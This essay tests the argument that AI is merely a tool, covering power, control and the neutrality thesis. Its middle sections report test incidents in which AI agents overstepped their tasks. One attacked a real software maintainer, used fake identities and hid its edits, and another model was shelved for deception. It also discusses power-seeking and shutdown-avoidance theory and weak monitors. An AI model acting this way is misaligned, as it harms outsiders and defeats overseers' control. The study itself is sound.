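# Is advanced AI only a tool? The instrumentalist argument and the claim that AI changes who holds power

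## What the tool argument claims and where it can fail

Instrumentalism is the view that a technology is a means, and that people decide how to use it and to what effect. (It is unrelated to "instrumental convergence", the idea in AI safety that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same resources.) The view is old, and most people talk about machines this way most of the time. Crul (2023), in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*, traces it to Aristotle, for whom natural things, such as trees, develop by a principle of their own, while an artefact, such as a table, takes its form and purpose from whoever made it.

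Applied to AI, the instrumentalist view is reassuring because it implies that people will keep power, since they choose the ends however capable the systems become. Some critics reply that AI is no longer a tool. Others accept that it is a tool but still reject the reassuring conclusion. The second position is more surprising, and whether it is right depends on which step in the reasoning fails.

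### The argument in five steps

Instrumentalists seldom number their premises, but a fair reconstruction would be:

1. AI has no purposes of its own.
2. A thing without purposes is a neutral means.
3. People and their institutions decide how to use it.
4. So the outcomes are human choices.
5. So AI does not itself change who holds power.

An essay by the Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, gives the fullest version of the argument's early steps. It argues that people must tell machines what to value and how much, and that more intelligence does not change this, because only living things have preferences. The essay then applies the argument to a hard case, autonomous weapons. It grants that these weapons can now select and kill a target without a human decision at that moment, and mentions AI-powered drones that attacked soldiers in Libya in 2020. But it holds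 that the humans who programmed and deployed the weapon are still responsible, because they built it and described what it should attack.

The second step is the neutrality thesis, the claim that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and favours no one until someone uses it. Times Higher Education's *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning* points out that thinking of AI as a tool suggests both moral neutrality and a high degree of control. These properties are separate, since a train with failed brakes serves nobody's purposes in particular but is still out of control.

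The third step contains a similar slide. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent that could take power from people. It describes AI as a tool that "should remain firmly under human control". This recommendation is sensible, but the argument depends on people in fact deciding how to use AI, which doesn't follow from the claim that they should.

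The conclusion hardly appears in careful versions of the argument. The Internet Governance Project asks outright what part technology plays in redistributing control, and accepts that digital systems can increase the scope and scale of organisations. The conclusion comes more from people who say "it's only a tool" to someone who is worried about power.

### Power, control and the operator

Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes, including against the wishes of others. This is close to the definition given by the sociologist Max Weber (1922) in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, where power is the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever the basis for that probability. The structure of power means who can get what done in a society and whose cooperation they need to do it. The operator of an AI system is the person or organisation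 whose instructions it follows.

Control is different from power over others. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change one's goals. Its example is a farmer who commands his fields and has an excellent harvest, but goes hungry because he cannot cook. Under this definition, control always belongs to someone in particular, at some particular level, so the claim that "humans are in control" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans and what they control.

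### A minister and 10,000 clerks

Suppose a finance minister runs a tax office where 10,000 clerks settle 20 million returns a year. The minister replaces all the clerks with an AI system that follows every order it receives.

AI can change who holds power even if the instrumentalist is right about everything through the fourth step: the system has no purposes, it would work as readily for a good minister as for a bad one, and people decide whether to install it and what to order. Before the system was installed, a minister who wanted to audit political opponents needed clerks to open the files and other clerks who noticed to keep quiet. Now the minister can just type an instruction. The audit is a human choice in both cases, so the fourth step holds, but the minister needs the cooperation of 10,000 fewer people.

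So the fifth step does not follow from the fourth, because where an outcome comes from does not determine how power is distributed before and after. A human choice can still change whose cooperation the next choice requires. One possible case is enough to show that the inference is invalid, though not that any real government will behave this way.

An instrumentalist can reply by stressing the word "itself" and saying that the minister, not the software, changed the structure of power. That is fair, but on this reading the conclusion is compatible with any transfer of power that a human being started, so it can no longer reassure anyone. "Power stays with people" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that machines do not get the power, or that the people who have it now will keep it. The clerks could accept the first claim and still be right to worry that the second is false.

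A better repair is to add the premise that courts, elections, legislatures or the press would provide the restraint that clerks once did. That premise may well be true, but it is a claim about institutions, and nothing about tools supports it.

### Two kinds of obedience

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "compliance" in two senses. Machine compliance means that an AI system does what its operator instructs. Human compliance means that soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers give those in power the cooperation they depend on. Writers have linked both to control, but mostly in separate literatures.

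Chin and colleagues review work on AI risk and find that "loss of control" most often means being unable to constrain the AI itself, and less often means losing hold of the things people ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. In the more common sense, the minister's system is completely under control.

Weber's term *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", means the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. It requires some voluntary submission, and ruling a large number of people normally requires a reliable staff. Custom, affection, material interest and ideals all help to bind the staff to the chief, but Weber thought these too weak without a belief that the chief's authority is legitimate. He also considered the extreme case of a regime so secure behind its bodyguards that it stops pretending to be legitimate to its subjects. Even such a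 regime depends on its guards, so, he noted, the basis of the chief's authority over them still matters.

An obedient AI system replaces staff and doesn't need to be given reasons, which is part of its appeal to governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that AI officials, if their operators manage to control them, would build no power bases of their own, take no bribes and never challenge authority out of personal conviction. The first two are clear improvements, but they come with the third, which removes a check on authority.

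The tax office is a realistic setting for this. According to the trade publication Tax Notes, President Richard Nixon wanted a head of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) who would "do what he's told" and go after his enemies. His first commissioner, Randolph Thrower, clashed with the White House over politically motivated audits until Nixon removed him. In September 1972, the president's aide John Dean gave the next commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of names. According to Time's *More Evidence*, Walters told Dean that acting on it would be "disastrous". He and the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, kept refusing under further pressure. In 1973, Walters gave the list to congressional investigators.

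Nixon and his aides also talked about firing everyone whom earlier administrations had hired. On the tapes, his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, explained that White House officials had usually held back from such firings because they worried about how to restaff the agencies. That worry protected employees, including those who said no, but the minister with the AI system doesn't have it.

The episode is weaker evidence for the value of clerks than it looks, because the refusals recorded in detail came from two commissioners and a cabinet secretary. A minister who automates the clerks may still face people at that level. Human staff can also be willing accomplices. Dean boasted of a man inside the agency who had given him material outside official channels. Relying on human staff gives many people with careers and consciences a chance to refuse, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will.

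### What the minister can no longer see

The minister in the example also loses something. A minister who read one file every five minutes, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 24,000 of the 20 million files in a year. A random sample of that size would easily reveal a common error. But if the system mistreated one taxpayer in 10,000, or 2,000 people a year, the sample would contain two or three of them, and each case would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

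The minister could not read 20 million files when clerks handled them either, but the 10,000 other readers are now gone, and any of them might have noticed a strange instruction and asked about it. An instrumentalist can answer that software may keep more complete records than clerks did, and that a court could search them. This is a good answer if someone other than the minister holds the records and has the right and the means to search them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the means will exist, because AI decisions may become too complex for meaningful human review, and the review may then depend on yet more AI.

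The minister therefore gains power over other people, because nobody inside the office can refuse, but perhaps loses some control, because no one, including the minister, fully knows what the office is doing. Power and control can change in opposite directions, so it helps to distinguish between them.

The actual IRS is quite different. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report*, from the inspector general who oversees the agency, records that 31,273 employees, about 30 percent of the workforce, left or accepted an offer to leave between January 2025 and January 2026, including about 32 percent of tax examiners, who review and process returns. The government was shrinking its workforce through resignation and early retirement schemes, not replacing these employees with a finished machine. Government Executive's *The IRS wants to shrink its workforce by nearly 4,000* (2026) described a plan for further cuts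 in which technology would make up for the lost staff. By October, the agency had made more than 4,000 hires in the year and its headcount had barely changed, as Heckman (2026) reported in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*.

The example also needs correcting in light of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit for the US Congress. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and another 77 in development. The audit also found that the agency's research group had lost 63 people who worked on AI, and that the lack of a plan to replace their skills put the whole effort at risk. A minister who has dismissed every clerk still needs engineers, probably a supplier, and taxpayers, most of whom pay without anyone forcing them. The minister depends on fewer and different people but, on present evidence, could not act alone.

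### Three places power can go

In the tax office example so far, power has shifted from many clerks to one minister, and the system has followed its instructions throughout.

People can also lose power to processes that nobody directs. Suppose the minister orders the system to collect more of the tax owed at the lowest cost. The system revises its audit rules every week, the taxpayers' own AI systems change how they file, and another system drafts amendments to the law in response. Each system does what its operator asks, but no one has chosen the resulting tax regime. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control in this way without any AI gaining it. The Internet Governance Project would find little new here, since markets, languages and bureaucracies have always coordinated people without being under any one person's direct control. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those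 older processes depended on human labour and judgement, which kept them roughly in line with what people need.

Finally, power can pass from people to AI systems if machine compliance fails and a system pursues ends that its operator never set. It might also happen less visibly, if the minister gets used to asking the system which orders to give. Whether this counts as a transfer of power depends on whether an AI system can have goals at all. Chin and colleagues are willing to say that a system sets goals if its behaviour is goal-directed enough, whether or not it is conscious. The Internet Governance Project holds that only living things can set goals.

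These three shifts only roughly match the common division of AI risks into misuse, structural risks and misalignment. For example, a minister who lawfully automates an office and never audits an opponent changes whose cooperation the government needs without misusing anything.

### Who disputes which step

Strict instrumentalists accept all five steps. People who regard AI systems as agents, which choose their actions to pursue goals, reject the premise that AI has no purposes of its own. Philosophers who think that tools favour some people over others reject the neutrality thesis, for bridges as much as for chatbots. Those who see AI as a "normal technology", which institutions can absorb as they absorbed earlier ones, rely on step 3 and in effect supply the premise about institutions that step 5 lacks.

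Writers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI replaces people little by little, dispute steps 3 and 4 together. They argue that competition leaves no one free to decide otherwise and that nobody chooses the outcome. Those who fear that obedient AI would let a few people rule alone can accept the first four steps and reject only the conclusion. Those who doubt that the operator of an obedient system stays in control also object to step 4, but on the grounds that the minister could neither foresee nor check the outcome and so can hardly have chosen it.

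## The claim that AI has no purposes of its own

The tool argument assumes that AI has no purposes of its own, a premise Yuval Harari rejects. In an interview on *The Daily Show*, he said that AI is "not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent new ideas by itself, which no earlier technology could do. Margaryan, who works on digitalisation at Copenhagen Business School, replied in August 2025 that calling AI an agent is an increasingly common mistake. She argues that agents act with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, which machines cannot do.

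Her four terms closely follow the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of human agency. For Bandura, intentionality means forming a plan and a strategy for carrying it out, and forethought means letting an imagined future guide what one does now. Self-reactiveness is the capacity to regulate one's conduct while carrying out the plan, and self-reflexivity is the capacity to examine whether one's thoughts and actions are sound.

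It matters whether this list describes behaviour or an inner life. If it describes behaviour, it isn't obvious that machines lack these abilities, since a chess program already looks ahead and revises its plans. If it describes an inner life, no behaviour could be enough. Margaryan seems to mean an inner life, since she objects to treating what an algorithm does as equivalent to agency. But she also writes that machines are "currently" incapable of these things, which sounds more like a claim about the technology of 2025 than about what machines are by nature.

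### Why people might keep hold of the ends

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, makes a version of the case that depends less on psychology. He argues that people decide what tasks AI performs, and that when laboratory systems have pursued something their designers did not intend, the designers have noticed and corrected it. He adds that intelligence does not by itself give anyone physical power.

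The Internet Governance Project argues that computers depend on people for energy, materials and code, and that people can switch them off. To act against its program, a machine would have to be alive, in the sense that it could supply itself with energy, reprogram itself and reproduce, and had an instinct to survive. Drawing on the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines, the project concludes that physical independence is the hardest of these to achieve. It thinks engineers are no closer to that than they were in 1950. It also argues that making a machine more intelligent does not make it alive. Viruses, cockroaches and rats are very good at surviving and competing with people without being super-intelligent, so the project believes a government worried about a rival form of life should inspect biotechnology laboratories instead.

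This is a good reply to anyone who expects a computer to become conscious and start fending for itself. But power does not require self-sufficiency. Most powerful people could not generate their own electricity or grow their own food, and a dictator does not need children to rule. Powerful people have power because others do things for them. A system that can persuade, pay or deceive people could act through them in the same way, and would not need a body to do so, just as a head of state does not need physical strength.

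The argument from the off switch is better, but only if somebody notices when to use the switch. It therefore depends on Mueller's empirical claim that designers do notice, and a lot of evidence about that claim appeared in 2026.

### Who answers for the machine

Some people refuse to call AI an agent for a moral reason that doesn't depend on what the systems are like inside. If a company can say that its AI decided, it may escape blame for what it built or deployed. The Internet Governance Project complains that loosely calling machines autonomous distracts attention from the people who deploy them and from the incentives and property rules those people act under. Margaryan, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, similarly argues that when people describe agency as passing to machines, it really passes to those who design and control the machines. She also objects to the phrase "human-AI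 collaboration" because, she argues, collaborators must be capable of moral responsibility.

The worry is reasonable, but calling an AI system an "agent" doesn't have to excuse anyone from responsibility. Courts commonly hold employers liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even though employees aren't tools. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of somebody else, who may then be responsible for the agent's actions. A legislature could make companies fully responsible for their AI systems without settling whether the systems have goals.

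A person can also be responsible for an outcome without having chosen it. A dog's owner, for example, may have to pay for a bite that he neither wanted nor saw coming. The tool argument depends on outcomes being human choices, because only then do they show that people are deciding what happens. The argument from responsibility identifies someone to blame, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that this person chose the outcome.

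### The test of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a routine test of hacking ability in which each AI agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took action against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs.

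In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to complete the task the testers had set, and kept looking for ways to do so when it proved difficult. This fits Mueller's account up to a point, because people set the task and there was no sign of a rival life form with ambitions of its own. But the testers didn't choose the method that affected the maintainer.

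The incident also offers support to those who stress human responsibility. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and had switched off the filters developers normally use to block misuse. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible by permitted means, and the instructions did not specifically prohibit targeting outsiders. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the common failure in this and similar incidents was that nobody was monitoring the systems.

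People are responsible for all of that, but it doesn't explain everything. In some runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task as intended and went outside anyway. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from a particular point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models under similar conditions. If the result depends on which model is running even when the instructions and the access are much the same, then something about the model is part of the cause. Its developers introduced it through training, but presumably not on purpose.

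The agent may have mistakenly believed that the maintainer wasn't real, since its written reasoning often described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about what it was about to do. With enough additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every sample.

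The model's grounds for treating the maintainer as fake were often poor. In some answers it cited the date being 2026, which was the correct date. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive, if that is the word, was most likely to finish the task, though they describe their evidence about the cause as indirect. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A direct order therefore worked far better than any amount of information, but it still failed too often to be relied on as a safety measure.

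### Noticed and corrected?

Later Anthropic models look much better. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack outsiders to solve its task. Mythos 5 attempted the attack in 60 percent of samples. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 never did. Mueller could take this as an example of the process he describes.

The newer models also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model reliably acts as intended. The researchers therefore can't say whether the models have improved or have become better at recognising tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32 percent of samples, but its score is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 percent of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

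It is also unclear how widespread such behaviour is outside tests. Anthropic reviewed four other incidents in which its models reached real systems during security evaluations. An outside partner had mistakenly connected the models to the internet while telling them they were in a simulation. A search that included a second look at 9.2 million flagged transcripts found nothing else as severe, which suggests that serious cases are rare, but they do happen outside laboratories. Anthropic (2026) recounts that after a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

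The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic as confident that its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately. But Anthropic had concluded that a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. In July, AISI shut down every run within an hour of its security team seeing unusual data leaving the system, but by then the activity had gone on for about three days, from the 25th to the 28th.

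The best recent example on Mueller's side is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI found the fault before release and gave up the launch because of it, as one would hope.

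The fault arose, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, because the model had become better at seeing jobs through to the end. Jain said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Customers want that persistence, and each new model may balance it differently against staying within scope, so developers are unlikely to fix the problem permanently.

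### Whether purposes have to be inner

A strict instrumentalist can accept all these facts and still deny that any AI system had a purpose. On this view, the model produced text and commands, and people apply words like "deceive" and "pressure" to the result. This may be correct, but conclusions about power don't seem to depend on it.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the philosopher William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card is in the way, the filings press against it and stay there, whereas Romeo finds a way around or over a wall. His end stays fixed while his means change to suit the obstacle. James was interested in minds, but anyone can observe this difference from the outside. The agent in the July test was much more like Romeo than like the filings. When one route failed it tried others, and when someone challenged it, it changed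 what it had already done.

Power over outcomes seems to require no more than this. Weber's definition does mention a will, so someone who follows it strictly can insist that a thing without a will cannot hold power. But then people will sometimes lose power without anyone gaining it, much as Chin and colleagues say of control. So even if AI has no purposes and therefore cannot hold power, people may not hold it either.

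The instrumentalist's better reply is that the operator set the goal in the July test. The testers wanted the data, and the agent went to get it. This is true, and it separates the case from stories about machines with projects of their own. But an operator who sets a goal and leaves the means to an agent also hands over a good part of the decision. If an employee forges signatures to meet a sales target set by head office, the directors may well be liable, but they did not choose the forgery, and the source of the target makes little difference to the people whose signatures were forged.

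The premise that AI has no purposes is either doubtful or too weak to support the instrumentalist argument. If having a purpose means finding new ways to reach a goal when obstacles appear, some AI systems already have purposes. If it means having some inner state, the premise may be true, but it doesn't follow that people chose what the system did.

### From having goals to seeking power

It is still a long way from an agent that oversteps a task to Harari's technology that takes power from people. The usual bridge is instrumental convergence, with power as the thing that almost any goal would call for. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this idea runs together claims of very different strength:

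- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people would find great power useful, but far fewer seek it at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The argument that AI will disempower humanity needs the claim that AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad objects that its defenders mostly argue for a weaker claim.

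One common defence starts from misaligned goals, meaning goals that people did not intend or would not want. Training can easily produce these. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that such errors occur and may go undetected, but he doubts that they will become large enough to cause a catastrophe. The examples mostly involve simple systems, and language models understand what people want far better. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours if that were the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

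Later evidence has weakened this part of his case. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about harm, it gave the right answers too, but it went ahead anyway when it was working on the task. They found the same gap in six of the seven models they compared, although in some it shrank or disappeared when they worded the question differently. A model's reply to a hypothetical question is evidence of what it understands, but it is weaker evidence of what it will do than one might have hoped.

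Thorstad is on firmer ground with the attempts to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. The best known comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

Here R(*s*) is the reward the agent gets in *s*, V* is the largest total reward it could collect starting from *s*, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front only keeps the total from growing without limit. Power in this sense is roughly how well placed an agent is to get whatever it might want.

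The main result rests on counting. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places, A and B, where it can stay as long as it likes. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the three outcomes (off, A and B) in six ways. An agent that cares mainly about the long run will prefer to be off in two of these cases and to keep running in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one state offers all the futures that another offers, allowing for a change of labels, then at least as many reassignments of the rewards make the first state more powerful than the second as make it less powerful. Shutdown offers only one future, so agents will tend to prefer to keep running.

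Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, has pointed out that an agent that wants to keep its options open might even prefer to keep people around, because without them it would have fewer agents to interact with.

He also shows that the counting argument is easy to reverse. He replaces the single "off" state with a region he calls Dreamland, where the agent can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten such states and the room has two, the best state to stay in is in Dreamland for five out of every six ways of assigning the rewards. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would go to Dreamland. Either the danger is very easy to solve, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

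Thorstad's most damaging objection is that agents don't acquire their values by drawing them at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a street crossing than to help her across, but that doesn't make the average passer-by dangerous. An agent's values depend on how it learned, and the model of Turner and colleagues doesn't include learning. This seems right, but it makes the dispute about what training rewards. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion allows them to finish the job. If so, that is a reason to expect some overstepping that doesn't depend on counting possible values, although a model that oversteps to pass a test is still far from seeking power over humanity.

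Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish catastrophic power-seeking, which is a weaker claim than that it won't happen. He leaves open the possibility that AI systems may pursue ends by means nobody authorised, or have faults that nobody detects. He also does not argue against the possibility that people will use obedient systems to gain power over others, since this would not require an AI to want anything.

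### Keeping AI a tool

Some of the people most worried about AI agents have proposed building AI tools instead. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for overlooking the difference between an agent and a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. He argued that a very advanced AI could work the same way, calculating which action would best serve some aim and explaining the result without carrying out the action.

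The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that such tools would lose out to agents. Requiring a person to approve each step slows the system down, so a firm that lets its software act will beat one that requires approval. He also argued that agents will be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem will learn more than one that only answers questions. So even someone who only wants good advice has a reason to prefer an agent.

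Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took a middle position in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to automate more and more work, including AI research itself, through a large collection of services that each perform a bounded task. The collection could be extremely capable even if no single part of it was a general agent with long-range plans. The July test is a problem for this idea because its task was also bounded, but that did not limit the means the AI used.

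By 2025, the idea had become a policy proposal. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to encourage systems that lack at least one of the three. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives two examples of the second kind: an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable, and AlphaGo, which is brilliant at one game. Aguirre compares the choice between the two kinds of system to one between a pet tiger and a chainsaw, and does not claim that tools are safe.

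Aguirre also argues that control over a tool means that people should make the key decisions themselves, and that a system's makers should guarantee the limits of anything it does alone. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure with a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other fields where failures kill people. He hopes mathematical proof could eventually supply the reason. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a system like Mythos 5.

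When Aguirre wrote this, he could describe most AI systems as leaving the important decisions to people, but that was changing quickly. In October 2026, AISI (2026) said it was interested in alignment because people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision, and OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex to do more complex work with less human help. Agents are now in ordinary use, largely for the commercial reasons Gwern gave.

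This history creates a difficulty for anyone who says that AI simply is a tool. If keeping AI a tool takes design rules, legal limits and perhaps mathematical proofs, none of which a hammer needs, then AI can also be something else, and developers can choose to make it so. Instrumentalists could answer that every artefact gets its character from its makers, as Aristotle thought. But that answer concedes that AI need not be a tool, because makers who can build a tool can also build an agent, and they have been doing so.

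The worry about power does not depend on machines disobeying. Suppose every AI system did what its operator instructed, by means the operator would accept, as Aguirre wants. The AI in the July test would never contact the maintainer, and most of Harari's fears would look misplaced. But Aguirre counts the combination of high capability and high loyalty among the dangers of tools. Someone who wants to make chemical weapons today needs a team of chemists, and has to persuade them to do something they can see is wrong. A capable and loyal AI would remove that need, just as the finance minister who replaced 10,000 clerks no longer had to persuade anyone.

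## The claim that tools are neutral, and the reply that they favour some people over others

The second step of the tool argument is the neutrality thesis, the claim that technology in general is a neutral means. An AI that serves whoever commands it, for any purpose, seems to be a perfect example, since it would help a poisoner as readily as a relief agency.

Most people who hold that tools are neutral think it too obvious to argue for. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) gives some examples. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which its owner can use to build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry observed that GPS began as a way to help launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. The philosopher Joseph Pitt is unusual because he has worked out an argument for neutrality.

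In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, Pitt (2014) defines a value as a person or group's endorsement of some preferred state of affairs, where the endorsement moves them to act. He argues that if a bridge contained moral values, we ought to be able to find them by examining it. But he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. Different people may also attach different values to the same bridge, so even if it somehow held values, it would be very hard to say which ones, and the claim that it held them would tell us little.

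Heyndels, a philosopher at KU Leuven, thinks the two sides disagree because they have different ideas of what an artefact is. Pitt treats an artefact as a physical object, and physics has no terms for values. It has no terms for a broken hammer either, because a hammer is broken when it can't do what hammers are for, and that depends on the people who make and use them. If an artefact is something people made to do a job, a proper description of it has to mention the job. A historian who finds evidence that a city put spikes on its benches to keep homeless people from sleeping there has found a value by ordinary research.

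Heyndels also counts functions that the designer never had in mind. By most accounts Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but manufacturers kept making it partly for that purpose. A technology can also have functions that nobody intended. In 2009 an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, presumably because nobody had checked that it would follow both.

Pitt's thesis is that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so Heyndels needs only one counterexample, and the benches provide it. He is less convincing about the camera. He argues that it goes against the value of fairness because it contributes to social inequality, but he also admits that most objects contribute in some small way to a huge number of systems. By that standard, few products would be compatible with fairness.

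The question of power may not depend much on who is right about values. The neutrality thesis combines a moral claim, that technology is neither good nor bad, with a claim about advantage, that it favours no one until someone uses it. Pitt's argument is about the moral claim. If he is right that values exist only in people's heads, the spikes still keep a tired person from lying down, even when nobody is using the bench.

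### Designs that settle a dispute

In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political scientist Langdon Winner argued against the claim that tools favour no one. One of his two main claims is that a particular design can settle a dispute in favour of one side and keep it settled after people stop arguing.

His famous example is the roughly 200 low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who built many of modern New York's roads and parks, had them made too low for buses. According to Winner, Moses did this to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who often had no car, away from places such as Jones Beach.

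The evidence for the story is weaker than its fame suggests. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. One was with an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with a regional planner, Lee Koppelman, who remembered buying a yardstick, measuring a bridge and finding only eleven feet of clearance at the kerb. Joerges pointed out that American parkways banned buses and lorries anyway, apparently with one exception near Washington. Long Island also had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads. He compared the retelling of the story to Chinese whispers, with each writer passing on a slightly different version. Even Winner, in a later preface to *The Whale and the Reactor*, puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, which is a different road.

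In 2017, after Joerges's critique, the historian Thomas Campanella compared clearances and found that the bridges on one of Moses's Long Island parkways were about a foot lower, on average, than those on similar parkways north of the city. This makes it more likely that Moses wanted them low, though it doesn't prove why.

If the law already kept buses out, the bridges excluded nobody while the law stood. But a legislature can repeal a ban in an afternoon, whereas raising 200 bridges would take decades and a great deal of money. Low bridges could therefore still favour car owners over bus passengers after a repeal, whatever Moses intended. Heyndels adds that a possible case is enough to refute the claim that artefacts can never embody values. That is true, but a possible case doesn't show how often real designs embody them.

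Winner's less famous but more useful example is the pneumatic moulding machines that Cyrus McCormick II installed at his Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s, at a cost of about $500,000. Workers with little training could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more than those made by the old process. McCormick gave the machines up after three years. By then he had got rid of the iron moulders' union and the skilled men who had organised it.

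This case resembles that of the finance minister who replaces 10,000 clerks. If the new system made more mistakes than the clerks and cost more to run, an auditor might call the purchase a failure, but the minister could still have got what he wanted, an office where nobody refuses orders. Scrapping the system later would not bring the clerks back, just as abandoning the machines did not restore the union.

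In both cases someone intended, or is suspected of intending, to harm others. Winner thought that many of the most important cases involve no such intent. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so it paid only on large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973 the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600, while output rose. The researchers were trying to harvest tomatoes cheaply, and nobody had plotted against the small growers. Consumers may well have benefited.

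### Technologies that call for a certain kind of authority

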